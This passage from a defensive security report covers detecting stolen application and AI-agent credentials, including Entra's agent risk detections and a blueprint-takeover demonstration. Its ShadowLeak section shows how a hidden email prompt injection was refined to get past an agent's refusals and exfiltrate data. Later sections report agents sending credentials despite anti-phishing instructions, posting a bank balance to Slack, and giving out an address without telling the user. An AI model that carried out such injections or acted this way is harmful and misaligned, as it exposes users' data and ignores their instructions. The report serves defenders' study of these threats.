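As with Deskhand, the login and any second step happen only when someone first connects the application, in this case when an administrator linked Drift to Salesforce. The attacker later used a valid token, so they did not need a password or an approval on someone's phone.

Salesforce recorded logins in the attack on Cloudflare, but they were made by the integration's account, not by an employee. Requests that go straight to Salesforce with a valid token also bypass the service that handles the firm's employee logins, such as Entra or Okta, so that service cannot score them. In session theft, an analyst can at least check the usual locations and devices of the person whose session was stolen.

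An impossible-travel alert on the integration's account would have helped little either. Nearly 16 hours passed between the attacker's last recorded request from AWS and the first login from DigitalOcean. With a speed limit of 800 km/h, the two servers would have had to be about 12,600 km apart to trigger an alert. Comparing the attacker's logins with those from Drift's real servers might have shown faster apparent travel, but this happens every day with software that runs in several data centres.

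### A baseline for each integration

A baseline of Drift's own behaviour at each customer would have been more useful. It would include the addresses Drift connects from, its client name, the types of record it reads, the usual size of its queries, and whether it ever exports or deletes anything. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) argues that a baseline is easier to build for software than for people, because a program usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses. Salesloft had declared Drift's range before the attack, so customers could have used it without a learning period.

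At Cloudflare, a check against that list would have raised an alert on 12 August at 22:14, if the attacker's AWS address was outside Drift's range. The first large query on support cases came about 21 hours later. Even an analyst who didn't read the alert until morning would have had enough time to call the vendor and disable the integration.

A baseline that a detector learns is less reliable than a declared list. If the detector adds any address it has seen for a few days, it could accept the attacker's AWS server before the export. Defenders would then have to rely on the query history for a warning.

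Okta used its list of approved addresses to block requests rather than to raise alerts. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company's Salesforce account let employees and programs connect only from these addresses. When the attacker presented a stolen Drift token from another address, Salesforce immediately refused it. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described a "short burst of attempts" that didn't persist. Okta learned of the blocked attempts only when it searched the logs.

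Bradbury hypothesized that a single script had gone through all the victims at once. The name "Multi-Org-Fetcher" fits that idea, but Cloudflare's timeline fits it less well, because it includes several days of exploration and a pause of about two days before the export. The attacker may have used a script to test which tokens worked and then spent more time on the companies it could enter.

The main cost of an address list is maintenance. Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up the restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, and many services don't offer them. Suppose Ines's firm has 40 integrations and each vendor adds an unannounced address twice a year. The firm would have 80 false alerts a year. If a real theft happened once every four years, precision would be

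0.25 / (0.25 + 80) ≈ 0.3%

That is lower than the travel detector's precision in the earlier example, but that detector produced about 200 false alerts a day, and this one would produce fewer than two a week. If vendors announced three-quarters of their changes in advance, there would be only 20 false alerts a year. At a firm that blocks unknown addresses, as Okta does, an unannounced change would break an integration instead of raising a false alert, so the firm has a stronger reason to keep the list current.

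An address list wouldn't stop an attacker who sent the queries from the vendor's own servers, which may have been possible here because the attacker had access to Drift's AWS environment. Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that received it, for example with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The program signs each request with a private key, and the service rejects a token without a matching signature. Someone who copies only the token can't use it. But an intruder who can also use the key, or who controls the program, could still make valid requests, so a customer would have to notice the unusual queries.

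The same type of theft happened again within months. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them against its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta says the attackers could reach the tokens of more than 200 organisations. Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and its restrictions protected it again.

### Attackers' agents with stolen application credentials

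Drift was an AI product, but its language model played no known part in the theft. The attacker took tokens from the vendor's systems, and the result would have been the same if Drift had been a contact form with the same permissions. By contrast, in three attacks that Microsoft reported in 2026, attackers used AI agents as tools, and the stolen credentials belonged to applications.

| Case | Stolen credential | What used it | Clearest signal |
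|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Tokens that a vendor held for its chat assistant | Probably a script, at least in part | Addresses outside the vendor's range |
| Storm-3168, June 2026 | Credentials of two service principals | AI agent, according to Microsoft | A burst of destructive operations |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | A vendor's credential for its backup application | AI framework, scripts and an operator | A hosting company's address |
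| Exposed secrets, from October 2026 | Application secrets left in public code | AI agents | One address signing in to several organisations |

The ConnectWise case is the most similar to the Drift theft. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940 and its use of ARTEX. ConnectWise sells a backup service for Microsoft 365, and Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) reports that attackers had compromised a credential inside the vendor's infrastructure. The credential was a client assertion, a signed statement that an application presents to prove its identity. A backup service needs read access to mailboxes, files and chats to copy them, and write access to restore them. The attackers gained the same access at every customer that had approved the application. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that Huntress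 had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations by the evening of 16 October.

Entra recorded these as service principal sign-ins, which showed the application, the service it requested and the address of the request, but no user. The requests on 15 October stood out because they came from a hosting provider, while the backup application's traffic normally came from private addresses inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A thief would be harder to detect from Deskhand's token refreshes, because Entra logs them under Ines's old address.

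The attacker moved from one customer to the next within seconds, which Huntress took as a sign of a script with a list of targets. A single customer would have seen only one or a few entries from a strange address, so it could not have judged the pace of the campaign. It also could not have replaced the credential, which was in ConnectWise's directory, and could only disable the application, as Huntress advised.

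Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes ARTEX as an AI-powered framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Microsoft names six groups that it says have abused ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking credentials.

*Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (Microsoft, 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets that developers had published by accident. The attackers' agents then signed in as those applications and carried out further actions inside the organisations. Jones's news report on Microsoft's findings, *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (2026), adds that from 28 October a single address used valid application credentials to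 sign in to several organisations. In one case, the attackers took data from Azure storage accounts and key vaults, which hold passwords and keys.

Microsoft could see one address using the credentials of unrelated applications, much as Salesforce could with the Drift tokens. Each affected organisation could have found the address suspicious only if it had a baseline for its own application.

### The slow and fast parts of Storm-3168's attack

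Service principal sign-in logs record that an application obtained a token, but not how it used the token, so an investigator also needs the activity logs of the services involved. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an example from early June 2026, when an attacker used compromised service principals to explore and delete resources in Azure. *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the timings.

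The attack lasted about 18 hours. For nearly 16 of them, one service principal listed virtual machines and other resources, using just over 300 read operations. An ordinary inventory program could easily match that pace of about one every three minutes. A second service principal also explored the environment, at one point going through two subscriptions (separately managed parts of an Azure account) in five seconds. It later carried out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. The deletions took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded.

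A detector that counted operations would probably have raised an alert only in the last 35 minutes, when the rate rose about fourteenfold. Azure's standard activity log records changes and deletions but not reads, so a customer that relied on it might have seen little of the first 16 hours. A baseline of the kinds of operations each service principal normally performs could have helped more than a baseline of their number. For example, it could have helped a detector flag an application that started listing virtual machines at night and had never listed them before. The attacker also targeted the locks that protect resources from deletion, and an attempt to remove several of them would justify an immediate call to whoever runs the application.

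Microsoft calls the attack agent-driven. The group's history gives that some support, since the security company Sysdig had documented another of its attacks, in which a language model ran a ransomware operation from start to finish and wrote out its intentions as it went. In the Azure attack, though, every attempt to delete a database failed because it used an unsupported version of Azure's interface, which is more typical of a fixed script. Both explanations could be true if the agent had written a script and left it to run.

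### Risk detections for software identities

Microsoft uses the term "workload identities" for accounts that belong to software, and Entra ID Protection has separate risk detections for them. One, called "suspicious sign-ins", learns a service principal's normal behaviour over two to 60 days. It then looks for sign-ins with an unfamiliar IP address, network, country, client name, requested service or type of credential. This is close to the per-integration baseline that would have helped Drift's customers.

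This detection is meant to find changes like the ConnectWise sign-ins, in which the application suddenly connected from a hosting company's network. Storm-3168's attack is harder to assess. If the attacker signed in from an unfamiliar network, the detection could have flagged the sign-in, but if the requests came from a machine the application already used, only the later activity would have looked unusual. Because the detection runs after the sign-in, it could help a firm limit a long intrusion but might be too late to stop a three-minute export.

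Another detection, "leaked credentials", covers the secrets that ARTEX was used to find. Microsoft searches public code and known leaks for credentials and checks whether they still work. Attackers search the same places, so the outcome depends on who acts first. The credentials in the November report still worked when the attackers used them, so any warning either came too late or didn't lead anyone to replace them. Deleting a secret from public code isn't enough, because anyone who has copied it can keep signing in until the application's owner revokes it.

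## Microsoft's risk detections for agents with their own identities

Entra ID Protection has six detections for AI agents, in addition to those for ordinary service principals. They apply to agents on Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that gives agents their own accounts. These agents get their tokens differently from Deskhand, which affects what a thief can steal and what the detections can find.

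### How Entra represents an agent

Suppose Ines's firm builds an agent called Specbot to maintain a document site of parts specifications. A developer first creates a blueprint, the template that holds the credentials. Entra then adds a blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint in the firm's directory. The blueprint principal creates Specbot's agent identity. The blueprint principal and the agent identity are both types of service principal. A blueprint can have many agent identities in one organisation, each with its own permissions.

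Specbot can also have an agent user, a user account linked to its agent identity. The account gives it things a service principal can't have, such as a mailbox and membership of channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Colleagues could then email Specbot or mention it in a chat.

Neither the agent identity nor the agent user has a credential of its own. As Datadog Security Labs explains, Specbot's server signs in with the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity to use. Entra returns a token that can only be used in a further exchange. The server sends that token in a second request and receives an access token for Microsoft Graph as Specbot. Signing in as the agent user takes one more exchange.

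Anyone with the blueprint's credential can repeat these steps for every agent made from the blueprint. A thief who copied only Specbot's access token would control one agent, usually for about an hour.

Agents have three ways to sign in. Graeber staged each one separately in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* to see how the logs differed.

| Way of signing in | Access the agent has | Sign-in log | Agent type | Subject type |
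|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Its own | Service principal | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |
| As an agent user | The agent user's | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser |
| On behalf of a person | Only what both the agent and the person may do | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |

The value "notAgentic" means only that the agent isn't using an agent user's account, so an analyst who filtered out every row containing it would lose two of the three kinds of agent sign-in.

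Before an agent can act on Ines's behalf, she has to consent to the access_agent scope on its blueprint. Entra records her consent as "Add delegated permission grant". The scope isn't among the 24 in Red Canary's consent rule, although the agent in Graeber's test later received a token for sending mail and changing mailbox settings.

### What the six detections compare

Microsoft says Entra establishes a baseline of each agent's normal activity and looks for anomalies. The first two detections in the table clearly depend on that baseline, while the others can work without one. The ordinary triggers in the last column are illustrations and don't come from Microsoft.

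| Detection | What Entra checks | Misuse it may indicate | Ordinary change that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The resources an agent requests against those it usually requests | A thief looking for data outside the agent's job | The owner connects the agent to a new database |
| Sign-in spike | The number of sign-ins against the usual frequency | An attacker's automated tool | A backlog of work, or a bug that requests a new token for every file |
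| Failed access attempt | Whether the agent tried to reach a resource it isn't authorised to use | Someone trying a stolen token on other services | An administrator hasn't yet granted a permission the agent needs |
| Sign-in by risky user | Whether the person the agent acts for is already rated risky | A thief using an agent through a stolen account | The person set off a false alert of their own |
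| Confirmed compromised | Whether an administrator has marked the agent as compromised | Whatever the investigation found | A mistaken verdict |
| Threat intelligence | Activity against attack patterns known to Microsoft | A known attacker or method | An authorised security test |

Microsoft doesn't explain how narrowly it defines a resource, which affects how much the first detection can find. In Entra's sign-in log, the resource is often a whole service such as Microsoft Graph. If the detection uses that field, Specbot could move from parts specifications to payroll files without requesting an unfamiliar resource.

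Similarly, a sign-in spike is a rise in token requests, not necessarily in work. Specbot could read thousands of documents in an hour with one token, so a thief could quickly take many of them without causing a spike. A badly written agent could also cause a spike while reading very little.

The failed-access detection needs no history, so it could be useful on an agent's first day. But an agent may be more likely than an ordinary program to trigger it without being misused, because a language model chooses the agent's next step and may try to open something the owner never authorized the agent to open.

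The risky-user detection is the only one that links an agent to the theft of a person's session. If an intruder took over Ines's account and told an agent to collect her files, Entra could flag the agent because Ines was considered at risk. But if Ines used five agents on the day of a false travel alert, Entra could flag all five, although nothing about them had changed.

The administrator's confirmation only records a decision and doesn't detect misuse. Customers can't easily judge threat intelligence because Microsoft doesn't publish the patterns it uses.

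### Why travel and mailbox rules aren't on the list

None of the six detections covers impossible travel. The omission is reasonable for an agent because a company can run copies of Specbot in Dublin and Virginia under the same agent identity, or move it between them in seconds, and neither would be a sign of theft.

An unfamiliar network can still be a sign of misuse. Graeber expects an agent's IP address and client name to vary much less than a person's, and Okta made the same argument about integrations after the Drift thefts. Microsoft's detection for ordinary service principals already compares addresses and networks, but its list for agents has no equivalent. A firm can write its own rule that alerts when an agent identity signs in from a network it hasn't used before. The rule would need upkeep, as an integration's address list does, but it could catch a thief who used the blueprint's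 secret from another network.

Microsoft lists its two mailbox-rule detections for users but not for agents. An agent user can have a mailbox, and the agent user in Graeber's test had the permission needed to create rules in it. The user detections may apply to agent users, since they are technically a type of user, but Microsoft's list for agents doesn't show whether they do. A firm that collects Exchange's rule events can check for suspicious rules itself, whichever account created them.

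### A new project and a stolen credential

Suppose Specbot normally signs in 40 times a day, always to reach the same document site. If the sign-ins are independent of one another, the daily count will vary around 40 with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. A detector that allowed three standard deviations above the average would raise an alert at about

40 + 3 × 6.3 ≈ 59 sign-ins

Microsoft doesn't publish its threshold, so this one is only an illustration.

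In March, Ines asks Specbot to compare the specifications with stock records in a purchasing database. Specbot now signs in 400 times a day, far above the threshold, and it has never used the database before. Tomas has also forgotten to give it access to one of the services it needs. The sign-in spike, unfamiliar resource access and failed access attempt detections could all fire on the same day, even though Specbot is doing what Ines asked.

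In June, a thief steals the blueprint's secret. By then the baseline may have adjusted to 400 sign-ins a day, with a standard deviation of 20 and a threshold of 460. The thief signs in once as Specbot, receives a token that lasts an hour, and copies every specification on the document site. Specbot's count for the day is 401, the thief has requested only familiar resources, and no request has been refused, so nothing would trigger any of the three detections. The risky-user detection wouldn't fire either, because no person's account is involved. Threat intelligence might help if Microsoft already knew the thief's address or method.

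A careless thief who tried Specbot's access on mail, chats and several databases would be easier to find, because this could set off the same three detections as the March project. But these signals alone wouldn't distinguish that activity from a new assignment, or a careful thief's activity from Specbot's normal work.

How Tomas closed the alert in March would also affect alerts in June. The report on risky agents gives an administrator two ways to close a harmless alert. "Confirm safe" marks it as a false positive and tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" closes the alert, but Entra continues to flag similar activity. "Confirm safe" would seem to suit the stock comparison, which is now part of Specbot's job, but it could also suppress an alert about the careless thief. If Tomas chose "Dismiss risk", he might have to close the same alert every few days.

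Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for the six detections. Microsoft also offers no measurement to support the statement in its guidance on blocking risky agents that "legitimate agents are unaffected". The email security company PowerDMARC calls such blocking precise, also without a measurement. Blocking could affect a legitimate agent, such as Specbot during its March project, if Entra rated the three alerts together as high risk.

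New assignments alone could make precision low. Suppose the firm has 500 agents, each gets a new job twice a year, and one new job in ten triggers a detection. That makes 100 false alerts a year. If thieves misuse two agents in the same year and the detections find both, precision is

2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2%

Tomas could manage two alerts a week, since a call to the agent's owner would settle most of them. But blocking the agents automatically would interrupt legitimate work up to 100 times a year.

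### When the alerts arrive and which agents they miss

In May 2026, Microsoft listed all six detections as "offline". Datadog Security Labs quoted the line in July and wasn't sure whether the features were fully switched on. But in Microsoft's lists for users, "offline", as opposed to "real-time", means that Entra calculates the risk after the sign-in. The thief in the June example could therefore have finished copying before Entra assessed any risk.

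Microsoft has since announced faster controls. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that the company was adding continuous risk scoring and access granted to agents one task at a time. In November, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of "dynamic agent risk", a continuously updated view of each agent's risk that appears in four of its administration and security products. This view could still depend on detections that run late, so a firm would need to test how quickly a staged theft appears in it.

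The licence requirement has also changed. In the spring, firms needed Entra ID P2, which also covers the full set of detections for people. According to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), they now need either Microsoft Agent 365, a product for managing agents, or Microsoft 365 E7, a business bundle. The change was due to reach all customers by early August, and *Howto Target Agent Identities* (2026) records a matching change to the documentation on 7 August. A firm with only Entra ID P2 could therefore have no detections for its agents, even though it has the full set for its employees.

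The report on risky agents covers identities on Microsoft's Agent ID platform. Deskhand is an AI agent in practice, but it wouldn't appear there because it is an ordinary OAuth application. *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* (2026), an unofficial guide from March, says that Entra's security products didn't cover "classic" agents in Copilot Studio, which made up most existing agents at the time.

Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* argues that the biggest risk comes from agents that work through employees' own accounts and trusted devices. An agent in Ines's browser, for example, has no agent identity, so Entra can't rate it as risky.

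Microsoft said in November that agents on connected platforms from companies including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would automatically receive Entra agent identities, with the rollout due to finish in December. This should help firms list their agents and find out who owns them. It may help less with detection, because an agent that works entirely inside Salesforce could request few tokens from Entra, which would leave the first three detections with little to compare.

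### Why a flagged agent keeps receiving tokens

ID Protection rates an agent's risk, but Entra decides whether to issue a token under Conditional Access, a set of rules that administrators write and that can use the rating. Microsoft warns that without a suitable policy, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity or agent user by default. Specbot could therefore be at the top of the report on risky agents and still receive a new token every hour.

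Microsoft offers a policy template that blocks agents rated as high risk. When an administrator confirms that an agent is compromised, Entra sets its risk to high, so the template would block it starting with its next token request. The template wouldn't block an agent at medium risk, and Microsoft doesn't state which risk level each of the other detections produces. An administrator can also disable an agent, which prevents all its sign-ins without a policy.

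Another option is to block every agent that an administrator hasn't approved. This takes more work, but it doesn't depend on detecting a thief, and it also stops agents nobody knew about.

According to a post on Microsoft's community site, these policies can only block an agent and cannot require a second login step instead. A false alarm therefore stops Specbot's work until someone intervenes.

The policies also apply only when an agent identity or agent user requests a token, not when a blueprint requests one to create new agents. If Specbot were blocked, a thief with the blueprint's secret might therefore create a second agent with no history or risk rating. The new agent wouldn't have the permissions given to Specbot individually, but it would inherit any that the blueprint passes on to all its agents. A policy that blocked unapproved agents would stop it, but one that blocked only high-risk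 agents probably wouldn't.

### Datadog's attack through a shared blueprint

A blueprint can have agents in several organisations, and those agents all depend on the credentials held by the organisation that published the blueprint. In June 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the consequences with two test directories, one representing a parent company and the other its subsidiary.

The parent had published a blueprint called People Team Agents. The subsidiary had used it to create the Temporary Access Agent, which helps employees who are locked out. The agent can read the list of users and issue temporary access passes, which are short-lived codes that replace both the password and the second login step. The only formal connection between the two directories was a subsidiary administrator's consent to the blueprint.

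The researchers simulated an attacker who had taken over an account at the parent that had the Agent ID Administrator role, which let them add a new secret to the blueprint. The blueprint had no agents at the parent, so the secret seemed useless there.

A guest account in the parent's directory contained the subsidiary's web domain. The researchers used the domain to look up the subsidiary's directory identifier, which Microsoft makes public, and tried the new secret in that directory. Entra returned a token rather than an error, which meant the subsidiary had added the blueprint.

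The researchers used that token to list the blueprint's agents at the subsidiary. They found the Temporary Access Agent and obtained a token in its name through the usual two exchanges. They then issued an eight-hour pass for an account called "globaladmin" and logged in with full control of the subsidiary.

The researchers had the advantage of starting with a powerful role and finding an agent with a permission that few agents need. Microsoft bars agents from many dangerous roles and permissions, including the Global Administrator role, but it allowed this permission at the time. With a weaker agent, the researchers might only have been able to read a few files. But the first part of the attack doesn't depend on the agent's permissions, because whoever controls a blueprint can sign in as any of its agents in any organisation.

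Microsoft's own detections would probably have helped little. The attacker used the agent a few times, through Microsoft Graph, for something it had permission to do. The attack doesn't clearly fit any of the automatic detections, unless the agent was normally idle or the attacker's methods matched Microsoft's threat intelligence.

The parent had the best chance of noticing. Entra's audit log records a new blueprint secret as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management", the same entry it uses for ordinary applications. Few people should add these secrets, so Datadog Security Labs recommends alerting on each one. The subsidiary couldn't see that entry or the blueprint's list of credentials.

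The subsidiary could see how the blueprint signed in. Datadog Security Labs suggests searching the service principal log for entries with the credential type "clientSecret" and the agent type "agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal". If the parent normally used a certificate, the first sign-in with a secret would be a good reason to call the parent. But a secret appears in that log only after someone uses it, so the subsidiary would have no warning of a secret that an attacker had but had not yet used.

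Datadog Security Labs recommends these defences:

- Restrict the Agent ID Administrator role and any permission that lets an account or application add credentials to a blueprint.
- Replace blueprint secrets with certificates or with federated credentials, which let a blueprint sign in using a token from another trusted system.
- Remove permissions that an agent doesn't need, above all those that change other people's login methods.
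- Where possible, create a local copy of an outside company's blueprint, so that the firm using the agents also controls their credentials.

The first measure protects blueprints that a firm publishes itself, so it wouldn't have helped the subsidiary, whose agent depended on a role in someone else's directory. A local copy would have removed that dependence, but the subsidiary would then have had to secure the credentials itself.

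### Red Canary's investigations of agent activity

Graeber staged three suspicious actions in May 2026, one for each way of signing in, and then tried to reconstruct them from the logs.

**A new secret on a production blueprint.** In the first case, an autonomous agent called Agent001, which belonged to a development blueprint, added a secret to a production blueprint. Graeber considers this suspicious in itself, because no agent should be able to add credentials to a blueprint. A rule that detects this action therefore needs no baseline of the agent's past behavior.

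The audit entry gave the agent's name, the target and the new secret's identifier. It had no IP address, and the field for the agent's type wrongly read "notAgentic". In May, an analyst who searched the audit log for actions by agents would therefore have missed this one. Agent ID was still in preview, and Microsoft may have corrected the field since.

The audit entry also had no identifier that linked it directly to the other logs. Graeber matched it to an entry in the Microsoft Graph log by the agent's identifier, the type of action and the time, though the timestamps were 59 seconds apart. The Graph entry contained the IP address and a sign-in identifier, which Graeber used to find the sign-in entry that confirmed Agent001 was an agent.

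Graeber warns that matching entries by inference is prone to error, and the published logs seem to contain an example. The request in the Graph log has the development blueprint's identifier, but the audit entry refers to the production blueprint. This may be a mistake made in preparing the logs for publication, or the two entries could describe different requests. In a real case, an analyst would have to resolve the difference before deciding which blueprint to clean up.

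**A link in a Teams channel.** In the second case, an agent user called Mr. Roboto posted a link in a Teams channel, and a colleague reported it almost a day later. The Teams log recorded the account and the link, but not that the account belonged to an agent, and the address it recorded was Microsoft's. This time the entry included a token identifier, which Graeber could use to find the matching Graph and sign-in entries directly. The Graph log recorded the request's real origin, and the sign-in log listed Mr. Roboto as an agent user, along with its agent identity and blueprint.

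An agent user has no credential of its own, so it can't sign in interactively. A detector that uses only interactive sign-ins, like Elastic's travel rule, would therefore have no data on Mr. Roboto.

In the third case, Agent001 used Graeber's account to email an outside finance chief under the subject "Here is your invoice". The Exchange log identified the agent more clearly than the Teams log did, because it listed the agent and its blueprint alongside Graeber's name. It again showed a Microsoft IP address, and Graeber needed the Graph log to find the real one. The Exchange entry also shows that the agent hadn't set the message to be saved in Sent Items, so a person in Graeber's position might never have noticed it.

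The logs showed which agent acted, with what access and from where, but not why. Graeber lists three possible causes for the new secret: a prompt injection, an intruder in the account of the agent's owner, and theft of the blueprint's secret. The response depends on the cause. Replacing the blueprint's secret would stop someone who had stolen it, but it wouldn't stop a prompt injection in a document that the agent might read again.

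### Comparable products from Google and Okta

Google monitors a different part of an agent's activity, the environment where its code runs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service for agents that run on Google's own platform. The service looks for threats such as malicious programs, known attack tools, attempts to break out of the container that isolates the agent, and reverse shells, which give an outsider a command line on the machine. It reports findings in near-real time, so an analyst could learn of an attack while it is still happening.

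The two approaches would catch different attacks. If someone copied Specbot's blueprint secret and used it from a laptop, nothing unusual would happen on Specbot's server for a service like Google's to detect, but Microsoft's detections could at least examine the extra token requests. If an intruder instead opened a reverse shell on Specbot's server and used the tokens already there, a service like Google's could find the shell, while Entra might record the normal number of sign-ins from the normal address.

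Okta's velocity and new-location checks are a poor substitute for either, because Okta designed them for people's logins. The IP address restrictions that protected Okta in the Drift theft are more relevant to agents. They would stop the thief with the laptop, but not the intruder on Specbot's own server.

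## When a correctly signed-in agent is misled by an email

An outsider can misuse an agent by emailing a mailbox that it reads, without stealing its credentials or breaking into its server. *ShadowLeak*, which the security company Radware published in September 2025, describes such an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches websites and documents for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect the agent to Gmail so that it can draw on their messages. Radware showed that a single email could make it send private data from the mailbox to the attacker's server.

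### How ShadowLeak took data out of a mailbox

The attacker first sends the victim what looks like a routine office email. In Radware's example, the email is about a restructuring package. It also contains instructions for an AI assistant to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, add them to a URL, and open it. The attacker can hide these instructions from a human reader with tiny or white-on-white text.

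The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent then reads both the genuine personnel email and the attacker's, and opens the web address. Opening a page sends its full address to the server that hosts it, so the employee's details in the address reach the attacker even if the page is blank. The victim hasn't clicked anything and sees no sign of the web request.

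Radware needed several attempts to make this prompt injection work. The agent refused when an email asked outright for personal data, and again when the email presented the request as the user's own. It treated the link as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then claimed more authority in the email, described the link as part of a compliance system, and told the agent to keep trying after a failure. Finally, they had the agent encode the personal data before sending it, so the part of the system that sends web requests received only a harmless-looking string.

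That version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. A real attacker could test emails the same way on their own account, then send victims only the version that works. A model that refuses most malicious emails therefore offers less protection than its refusal rate suggests.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, two weeks before Radware issued its advisory. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expected it to work through other sources that Deep Research could read, such as shared files, calendar invitations and Teams messages.

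### What the identity log would have shown

Radware didn't publish sign-in records, but we can infer most of what they would contain from how the attack works. Suppose Deskhand's vendor adds a feature that looks up suppliers' websites for the morning summary. Deskhand still has only Mail.Read and offline_access. Overnight, Ines receives an email with a hidden paragraph that asks for her latest price list, and Deskhand reads it at six in the morning.

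| Field | What the logs show | Why the attack doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ines | Deskhand is working in her mailbox, as it does every day |
| Application | Deskhand's real identifier | The vendor's own program makes the requests |
| Token | One that descends from Ines's original sign-in | Nobody has copied or replaced it |
| Scope | Mail.Read | Reading the two emails requires nothing more |
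| IP address | Ines's old address in the sign-in log, Deskhand's server in the Graph log | The requests come from the usual machine |
| Time | Six in the morning | The hidden text has no effect until the daily run |

The travel, token and consent alerts would not trigger, because there would be no travel between sign-ins, no second machine using the token and no new approval. Even if Tomas checked every field himself, he would conclude that Deskhand was working normally.

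The theft happens in the next step, when Deskhand's server sends the price list to the attacker's server as part of a web address. Entra and Exchange have no role in that request, so neither records it. The Mail.Read scope doesn't prevent it, because a scope limits what an application can do in Microsoft's services but not what it does with the data afterwards. Deskhand can't send mail, but it can send the data out this way once it can open web pages.

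The firm's network tools would miss the request too. Radware points out that web filters and monitoring software on employees' computers can't detect traffic that starts in OpenAI's cloud, and SecurityBrief UK reports that the attack leaves no sign on the network that data has left. In two earlier attacks on AI assistants, EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, the data left when the victim's own program loaded an image, so a firm had some chance of detecting the traffic.

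The mailbox log would be more useful after someone had reported the malicious email and given Tomas a reason to look. He could then check whether Deskhand had opened that email and which others it had opened in the same run. This would give him a list of what might have leaked.

### Varonis's phishing messages to an OpenClaw agent

An attacker may not need hidden text to mislead an agent. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, tested whether an agent would fall for the kind of phishing emails that people receive. Varonis built the agent, Pinchy, on OpenClaw, software that lets people run an AI agent on their own machine. Pinchy monitored a Gmail inbox that Varonis had filled with invented business material, including passwords, customer lists and calendar invitations. One part of the agent read each email and planned a response, and another carried out the plan with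 a browser, a command line and Google's office services.

Varonis tried two sets of written instructions. The "generic" set covered only productivity. The "strict" set added instructions to beware of phishing and verify senders before acting on their requests. The underlying models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Email | With generic instructions | With strict instructions |
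|---|---|---|
| "Dan", a team lead, needs login details for a test system during an emergency | Sent cloud keys, database logins and server credentials | Also sent them |
| A colleague working from home needs this week's customer export | Sent records of 247 business customers | Also sent them |
| A link offers a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered made-up details, then recognised the scam | Blocked it immediately |
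| A fake timesheet application requests access through Google's real consent page | Stopped before giving consent | Stopped before giving consent |

Pinchy did well at the technical checks. In the consent test, it found the address where Google would send the approval, visited the site and judged it suspicious, more than most employees would do with the consent lures described earlier. But it sent the credentials to an outside Gmail address because the email claimed to come from Dan, even when its instructions told it to verify senders. It later acknowledged in its reasoning that it had broken the policy.

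Varonis calls these attacks agent phishing and distinguishes them from prompt injection because the attacker makes a believable request through a normal channel. A filter that removes hidden text would not stop Dan's email, which contains only an ordinary request from the wrong person.

The test was small, and Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each scenario, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. The test used invented data and gave the agent unusually broad access, although Varonis argues that many companies now connect agents to their inboxes in a similar way.

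An identity log would show the correct account and application for all four emails. But unlike ShadowLeak, the first two attacks ended with a message from the company's mailbox to an outside address, so the mail system would have recorded where the data went.

### Data sent to the wrong place without an attacker

An agent can cause the same harm by mistake. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, reports that the technology founder Shane Mac had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI. In October 2026, Mac said the agent had posted his personal balances and a detailed breakdown of his spending to his company's executive channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The post appeared under Mac's name. When he complained, the agent apologised and offered to delete the post.

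*Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the leak came after several agents shared one cloud computer. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents this setup as a feature, with a user's bots sharing a cloud computer and signing in to the tools the user already has. Information gathered for one job could then be available during another, including a job that involves posting to colleagues.

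Slack would presumably have recorded an ordinary post by Mac in a channel he already used. No outsider was involved, so there was no suspicious email to find or attacker's address to block. Even a detector that looked for new recipients would have had little to flag, because the post went to his own executive team.

In another case with no attacker, the recipient was new, but an alert for new recipients would still have been useless. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a Toronto man who let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. The agent accepted an offer and gave out the man's home address without telling him, and the buyer arrived late at night. Someone selling to the public deals with strangers all the time, so the alert would fire on every buyer.

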